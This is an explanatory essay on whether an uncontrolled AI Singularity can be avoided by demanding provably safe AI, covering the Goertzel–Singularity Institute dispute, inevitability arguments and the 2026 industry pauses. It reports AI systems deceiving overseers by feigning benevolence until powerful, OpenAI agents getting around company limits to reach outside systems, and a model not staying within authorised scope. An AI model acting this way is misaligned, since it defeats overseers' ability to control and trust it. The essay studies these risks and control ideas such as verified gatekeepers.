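# Whether the Singularity can be avoided by demanding provably safe AI

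## The claim, the counter-claim and where they come from

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself or its successors so fast that humans can neither predict nor control what follows. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers assume the Singularity will happen and argue only about when. Others hold that people can avoid it by refusing to build any AI until it has been shown to be safe. Critics of this second view object that whatever keeps a powerful AI safe would also have to be intelligent, so demanding safety may still lead to the Singularity.

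### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism early, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then occur. He thought the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

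The argument took its standard form in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He did not expect machines to settle at the human level, because a machine of ordinary intellect would be poor value when anyone able to build one could probably get ultraintelligence for about double the cost.

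Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued such a machine at a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, but added that the value could be positive or negative. In his most famous sentence, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

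The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, causing a runaway "beyond any hope of control" after which existing models of the world no longer apply. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one of his four routes to it. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A rule that covers only AI would not cover at least some of these routes.

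People have since conflated three things under the name "Singularity" that can occur separately. The mildest is fast progress, in which science or the economy speeds up but people still decide its direction. Vinge did not count this as a Singularity. He thought that without superhuman minds, the result would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Whether this process explodes depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting the first, which is ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the total keeps growing until it reaches a limit set by hardware or physics. Nobody has a reliable value for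 *k*, and it need not stay constant, because the easy improvements tend to come first.

Loss of control means humans can no longer correct or stop what the systems do. Recursive self-improvement makes this more likely because people have less time to react, but a slow loop in which people approve every step would not be a loss of control. Humans can also lose control without a sudden intelligence explosion in one machine. The economist Robin Hanson took roughly that view in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month, but thought it likely that economic growth would speed up suddenly, that most future intelligence would run on machines, and that competition would give those machines values people dislike.

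### The claim in three premises

The case that people can avoid the Singularity comes down to this:

1. A Singularity needs someone to build the systems that bring it about.
2. Building them is a human choice.
3. If people build only systems that someone has shown to be safe, no uncontrolled Singularity follows.

An uncontrolled Singularity is therefore avoidable. "Shown to be safe" can mean several things, the most demanding of which is "provably safe". This means that a checkable mathematical argument shows that the system meets a stated safety requirement, given stated assumptions. A looser standard is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

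The third premise is close to true by definition, since a requirement that let a system design uncontrollable successors would hardly be a safety requirement. Its weakness is that it needs *every* builder to comply and someone to be able to show that a system is safe. The second premise has a related weakness. Each company or government can choose not to build, but it cannot make that choice for the others, and Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban.

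Even the first premise needs some care, because Vinge imagined that the decisive step might surprise researchers who believed they were only adjusting some parameters. People cannot refuse to build a dangerous system if they do not recognise it, so any refusal has to take effect well before the system exists and apply to something an inspector can measure. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. The natural legal form is a conditional prohibition, a ban that ends when stated conditions are met, such as agreed evidence of safety.

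The claim is also ambiguous, because "avoiding the Singularity" can mean avoiding any Singularity or only an unsafe one. A safe Singularity may be possible even on the strict definition, under which nobody controls what follows. If the builders fixed the machine's aims beforehand and proved that it would keep them, the outcome could be good although no human steered it. Someone who wants to avoid only the unsafe kind should therefore hope that the proof succeeds. Demanding proof is an odd way to prevent every Singularity, because the demand blocks a system only until someone can meet it.

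### The "Scary Idea"

The demand for a provably safe design took shape in a dispute between the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Ben Goertzel, who both wanted advanced AI to be built. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and that it later switched to studying the dangers. Goertzel chaired the company Novamente and was working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of intellectual work rather than one narrow task.

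The Institute set out its own position in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues. They expected a dangerous AI to be indifferent rather than malicious. Humans need resources to survive, and an AI pursuing almost any goal could find other uses for those resources. It might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop. They also gave reasons to expect a sudden intelligence explosion. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time someone writes the right program, there may be surplus hardware ready to run many fast copies of it.

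Their remedy was "Friendly AI", whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it improved itself. They did not propose to prevent superintelligence, and thought its benefits and competitive advantage would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for a quite limited guarantee. They thought it might be possible to guarantee what an AI is *trying* to do, even through a million changes to its own code, without guaranteeing what happens in the world. Similarly, nobody can prove by inspection that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspector might establish that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Roman Yampolskiy and the Institute's research associate Joshua Fox asked for much the same thing in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), when they called for systems with human-friendly values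 "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement".

Goertzel read the Institute as claiming a good deal more. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, which Goertzel published on 29 October 2010, the Scary Idea is that progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to end the human race. That wording is his. Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in their paper that a broad range of designs *could* cause extinction. Goertzel complained that he could find no clear argument for the stronger thesis anywhere, so he put one together himself:

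1. A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI that starts with roughly human values is likely to drift quickly towards something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself recursively and gains enormously in intelligence, with little hope of anyone stopping it.
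4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept them all. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced. That premise would support little by itself, because engineers do not draw minds at random, and the argument needs the second premise to cover systems built on purpose. Goertzel rejected the second outright. Human value evolved, already exists in many different forms and, he thought, is fairly robust. On the third, he allowed that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before some AGI reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He objected to the fourth because showing that a frightening outcome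 is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. "Friendliness to humans" is a vague goal, and he expected any real AGI to contain a good deal of basic unpredictability. He wanted researchers to build early systems and study their ethics empirically.

This last objection is his best, because nobody can prove that a system has a property that nobody can state. Yudkowsky and colleagues partly concede this in the Institute's own paper, where they describe human values as extremely complicated and not visible to introspection. Even with a proof that a machine will keep its values, someone must still decide what those values should be. But Goertzel's alternative of studying early systems works only if takeoff is slow enough to leave time for it and weak systems behave as strong ones will. An AI that imitates benevolence until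 it has power would pass every early examination. The two sides disagreed less about ethics than about the speed of takeoff and whether good behaviour in a weak system is evidence of how a strong one will behave.

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, opened a published exchange with Goertzel by listing views they shared (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). They agreed that AGI is likely this century and that it could be an existential risk. They also agreed that humans are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, which counts against the claim. Hanson thought there was only a remote chance that a provably friendly design could do much to constrain a runaway machine. He saw little point in coordinating to prevent that outcome and feared an attempt at world government more.

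People later defended refusing to build superintelligence, and some of them dropped the demand for proof. The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers "No". It argues that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that the case for stopping does not need one. It treats the danger as the default outcome, not a small leftover risk that a proof could remove. Someone can therefore refuse to build without asking for a proof. Yampolskiy and Fox did ask for one, but they did not propose stopping.

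### The counter-claim

People who hope to avoid the Singularity by demanding safe AI face the objection that safety also requires intelligence. Keeping a powerful AI within bounds requires something that can understand what the AI proposes, foresee how it could go wrong and notice when the AI is misleading its overseers. If the AI is much cleverer than people, they cannot do this unaided, so another machine of comparable ability has to do it. The demand for safety then becomes a demand for more machine intelligence, and the second machine must be safe too. Good's 1965 condition already has this form, because it relies on the ultraintelligent machine to explain how to control it. Designers have looked for ways around the problem, including non-agentic AI, which predicts or explains but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. How much intelligence a safety mechanism needs depends on its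 task, and finding a proof is a very different task from checking one.

### The vocabulary of proof

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. A lift's specification might be that the doors never open while the car is between floors. "Do not harm people" is not yet a specification, because someone must first define harm, and what counts as causing it, in terms a proof can use. Goertzel complained that friendliness had the same problem.

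*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. For the lift, an engineer shows that the starting state obeys the rule, and that every step the controller can take from a state that obeys it leads to another that does. By induction, no sequence of steps can break the rule, however long. Testing cannot provide this guarantee, because a controller with 64 on/off signals has about 18 quintillion possible states and testers will see only a few of them.

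The *world model* is the mathematical description of the system's surroundings that a safety proof relies on. For the lift, it includes the assumption that the floor sensor reports the car's true position. If the sensor sticks, the doors may open onto the shaft even though the theorem is still true of the model. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. A proof based on the circuit diagram might establish that no program can alter a certain memory cell. But rapid changes to the cells on either side disturb it electromagnetically, changing its contents even though no program wrote to it.

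A *proof checker* is a small program that tests whether each step of a proof is valid. It doesn't have to find the proof, which can be much harder. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is an answer takes one multiplication. A checker can therefore be far simpler than whatever produced the proof, and simple enough for people to inspect. Some safety designs use this idea in a *gatekeeper*, a component that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid safety certificate. This is the most promising answer to the counter-claim, provided that the specification and the world model are right, which a checker cannot verify.

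### AI research by late 2026

Some leaders of AI companies think it is already too late to avoid the singularity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. By the companies' own accounts, however, AI research is still only partly automated. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.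 People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and the company's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

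## Judging whether the Singularity is inevitable

When Altman and Clark say that the singularity has begun, they are describing where current trends lead. The word "inevitable" confuses this with the separate question of whether people could still change those trends. Judging inevitability therefore requires asking both what would happen if nobody intervened and whether an intervention could work. Refusing to build is unnecessary if no Singularity is coming anyway, and futile if one is coming and nobody can stop it.

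### What would happen without intervention

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version of the argument that a Singularity would happen, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was superintelligence, which he set as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

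1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards.

Chalmers concluded that, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true without the sudden explosion that Good and the Singularity Institute had in mind.

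One of his reasons for the first premise was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for example by improving the hardware or the learning algorithm. The third premise depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% better than its designers can design a machine at least 10% better than itself, and so on.

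A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers's examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would be a disaster, and a law against building superintelligence would be active prevention. His argument applies only if there are no defeaters, so it cannot show that refusing to build superintelligence would fail. People who cite it as evidence that the Singularity is inevitable leave out this condition.

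The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts the conclusion even without defeaters. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans orders of magnitude behind. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system takes 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent, but after 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve has no upper limit as it nears month 18. Fast growth often doesn't last. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026.

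Thorstad has four further reasons for doubt. First, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity kept doubling every two years, but the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, so it had to put in far more money and labour. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researchers, so handing the research to machines would not remove it. Second, there are bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Third, physical limits such as energy, capital and the size of atoms will eventually slow improvements in hardware. Fourth, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

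Thorstad also attacks the proportionality thesis directly. Chalmers supported it by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the same relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

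A formula of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses helps to locate the disagreement. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. Suppose machines do all the design work, so that effort is proportional to their intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I* to the power *r*. Then, for some constant *c*,

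d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0, growth is exponential. If *r* is negative, each improvement makes the next one easier and *I* reaches infinity in a finite time. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the machines' yearly gains keep growing, but their percentage growth falls. If *r* is above 1, even the yearly gains shrink. Thorstad mostly gives reasons to expect a positive *r*, whereas proportionality corresponds roughly to an *r* of 0 or less.

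Evidence available by 2026 most weakens the last of Thorstad's reasons. He had challenged his opponents to find a plausible metric of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now has a reasonable candidate in its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Thorstad could fairly reply that companies were also rapidly increasing their spending on chips and researchers over this period. Exponential growth in performance is weak evidence about *r* when the inputs are growing exponentially too.

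Other evidence looks less explosive. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In a September 2026 data insight, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is fast but steady. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He can see unreleased models that Epoch cannot, so both accounts may be right, but outsiders cannot check his.

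The bottleneck argument has held up rather better. Suppose that the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "led" in August took 26% of the time, and that Claude could now do it instantly. If everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true limit is higher, because Claude also helps with the remaining work. But that work limits the overall speed until machines can do nearly all of it. The limit then rises very steeply, reaching a factor of 100 when 99% is automated.

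Thorstad doubts a stronger claim than the case for refusing requires. Humans could lose control of machines that outmatched them by much less than a human outmatches a mouse. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and that much progress may be enough for humans to lose control. The 2026 evidence does not show that a Singularity would happen if nobody intervened, but it makes the possibility serious enough for the second question to matter.

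### Arguments that nobody can prevent it

Vinge expected a ban to fail because each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids the advance just lets someone else get it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is more general: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is true and superintelligence is possible, a ban on superintelligence that lets other science continue would only postpone it. But the conjecture doesn't specify when any technology will arrive, and Bostrom argued that even if people cannot choose which technologies they end up with, they may still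 be able to choose the order, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. Someone demanding proof of safety mainly needs the proof to come before superintelligence.

A dispute at the start of the century was about whether people could deliberately give up a technology. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the resources of a large government, but he feared that small groups could misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

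The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that giving up whole fields would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, require a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as agreeing not to build nanomachines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment. His objections are strong against abandoning computer science but much weaker against forbidding a few enormous training runs. It is unclear whether anyone can draw the line narrowly enough, since a general-purpose AI can use the same abilities for medical research and AI research.

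AI companies have used inevitability as a reason to build. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work a calculated bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei called the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January 2026 essay.

Roger Dearnaley put illustrative numbers on this reasoning in a comment on the forum LessWrong, under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going right if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet if the competitor is certain to build it. If *q* is the probability that somebody else builds it after the company stops, and a world in which nobody does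 counts as one where things go right, then stopping gives a 1 − 0.4*q* chance of a good outcome. This is better than 80% whenever *q* is below one half, and at *q* = 0.3 it is 88%. The argument for building therefore depends on how strongly the company believes that somebody else will build it anyway.

The company's conduct also affects *q*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race. If so, each developer that builds because the others will also gives the others a reason to build. Competitive advantage explains why it is hard for one developer to stop alone, but it does not rule out all of them stopping together, since nobody would then be left to take the advantage.

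### Arguments that people can

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues the opposite in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human. "AGI is not inevitable", he writes. The only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on neural networks. This is so difficult and expensive that nobody does it by accident, and in a sense not doing it is easy.

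This partly answers Joy's worry about technologies that need only knowledge. It also bears on the legal scholar John McGinnis's argument in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that prohibitions would certainly be ineffective because AI research has many uses and is easy to hide. Software is easy to hide, but *Keep the Future Human* compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is scarce, costly and hard to produce. Aguirre does not think any company or country can easily stop alone. Governments would have to stop the companies and then agree to stop each other, starting with the United States and China each deciding that it does not want superintelligence. He argues that people can prevent it if the main powers want to, but getting those powers to want to is the hard part.

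He also expects AGI to become harder to prevent, because cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms will let developers achieve the same result with less hardware. A limit on computing power will then be harder to maintain or will have to be tighter. Prevention may therefore be possible now but much less so in ten years.

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He was responding to a claim, unverified at the time, that an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. He also said he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.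 The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

The same statement opens with the words "Superintelligence is arriving", so Wang seems to have meant that people can still choose what kind arrives and who controls it. He wanted the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley whom Common Dreams quoted, pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. The statement adds little to Aguirre's argument, but it is useful as testimony because Wang said that he had a choice, even though the head of a laboratory trying to build superintelligence has an obvious interest in denying it.

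### Restraint in biology

Biologists have held back from dangerous or repugnant work before. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would have put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that did not naturally carry them, and the second would have joined DNA from cancer-causing viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers largely complied, although no law required it.

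The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with physical and biological containment matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and by 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. This was a small-scale conditional prohibition, in which scientists stopped until they had worked out which precautions they needed. It shows that a research community can pause a promising technology because of a risk that nobody has yet observed, but it is not evidence that people will give one up permanently.

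Human reproductive cloning is the better precedent for lasting restraint. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, including Britain in 2001. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that the remaining technical barriers can be overcome. Yet nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. If the completion conjecture is true, humanity may still acquire the ability to clone people, but it would not necessarily use it.

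Cloning is a weak comparison because hardly anyone needs a cloned baby. Cloning one brings no military advantage and little money, carries a high risk of miscarriage and deformity, and repels most people. Vinge's argument predicts trouble only where there is a competitive advantage, so cloning barely tests it. One determined person can also break a taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad consensus against doing so, and a court later sent him to prison. The damage was limited to a few children, but a ban on uncontrollable AI might not survive even one such breach.

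### The AI pauses of 2026

The AI companies' own pauses are a more direct test, because these companies are competing for an enormous advantage. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions on its own work, and withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, a change consistent with Vinge's argument.

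OpenAI then paused some of its training twice, after its AI agents got around the company's limits and reached external computer systems. Axios reported the first pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

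The second pause covered more of the company's work. In September OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal use in which the models could operate tools. It wanted time to strengthen its security. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By then it had tightened security and blocked the training systems' access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

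*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Shelving a release costs money and protects the public from that model, but a developer could still use the model to help build the next one. Preventing recursive self-improvement therefore depends more on how a company uses a model internally than on whether it releases the model.

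Anthropic delayed its model at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

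Outsiders can't easily tell how much a delay like this sets a company back, because only the company knows what schedule it would otherwise have kept. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

Even so, these episodes are evidence against the crudest version of the inevitability claim, that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop anything. OpenAI halted valuable work in the middle of a race, and Anthropic says it did the same without an accident forcing it to. But each company acted alone, decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and stopped for only weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His remark and the February policy both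 suggest that a company can pause only for about as long as its lead lasts. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows a developer accepting that a rival will overtake it.

### Delay and avoidance

A simple calculation shows why restraint lasting weeks, or even years, may not prevent the Singularity. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance per year of triggering an uncontrolled Singularity, and that these chances are independent across developers and years. The chance that none of them triggers it in ten years is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.5%. If a restriction leaves only two developers, each with a 1% yearly chance, the ten-year risk falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

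With these invented numbers, removing three developers while the other two continue at a yearly chance of 10% would leave a risk of 88%. Keeping all five and cutting each one's yearly chance to 1% would leave a risk of about 39%. On these figures, a rule that slows every developer would reduce the risk more than one that stops most of them and leaves the rest alone. If one of the original five paused for six weeks and the others did not respond, the risk for that year would fall from about 41.0% to 40.2%.

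The weakest assumption here is that the developers' chances are independent. Developers hire each other's staff, read the same papers and buy the same chips, so a single breakthrough could bring them all to the threshold at once, and the obstacles that Thorstad describes could hold them all back. If the five always succeeded or failed together, with the same 10% yearly chance, the ten-year risk would be 65% instead of 99.5%. Competition matters too. When one developer stops, the others may speed up to take its customers or slow down because they face less competition, and a calculation with fixed chances leaves out both responses.

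Cutting the risk from 99.5% to 18% would be an enormous achievement, but it would mostly delay the Singularity. If the two remaining developers each keep a 1% yearly chance, the risk reaches 63% after fifty years and 87% after a hundred. As long as the yearly chance stays above some fixed positive level, the total risk eventually approaches certainty. To avoid the Singularity for good, people would have to make the yearly chance fall towards zero fast enough. If it began at 2% and halved every year, the risk over all future time would be only about 4%. But Aguirre expects limits on computing power to get harder to maintain, which means that the yearly chance under a fixed rule would rise.

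Delay can still be enough for someone who only wants to avoid an *unsafe* Singularity, provided that it lasts until people know how to build the system safely. Amodei argued for this kind of delay in a September essay. He wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but did not ask them to stop training models. The slowdown would have three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments across the world. Anthropic committed to only the first step.

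Amodei thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could act as agents and deceive people, so researchers had something to study, and he believed that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The value of a pause depends on what people can learn during it, which is also the best reply to the complaint that a pause merely puts off the same problem.

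Other leaders of AI companies supported Amodei, but governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, he argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips. In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

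Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for long enough without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. A handful of companies and a friendly government might gain enough time if Amodei is right about how quickly safety research can succeed, but not if Lifland is right. The time required also depends on how strong an assurance of safety people demand.

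## Choosing the standard of safety to demand

A regulator who forbids an AI until its developer has shown it to be safe must decide what standard the developer has to meet. The options, from strongest to weakest, are a mathematical proof, a numerical limit on the probability of harm, a safety case, and a set of tests that the system has to pass. They can overlap, since a safety case may include a proof and a numerical limit may rely on tests. A stronger standard gives more assurance but takes longer to meet, and if nobody can ever meet it, the prohibition becomes permanent.

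### A mathematical proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes in detail how a developer might meet the strongest standard. Its framework has three components: a world model, a specification, and a verifier that checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease, and the verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI works, provided the verifier can check its output.

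Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a black-box simulator; 2: a machine-learned model that people test against scientists' own models; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: a model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
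| Specification | 0: none | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties; 4: formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that humans audit; 6: handwritten formal rules for safety in general | 7: everything that humans might want, in every context |
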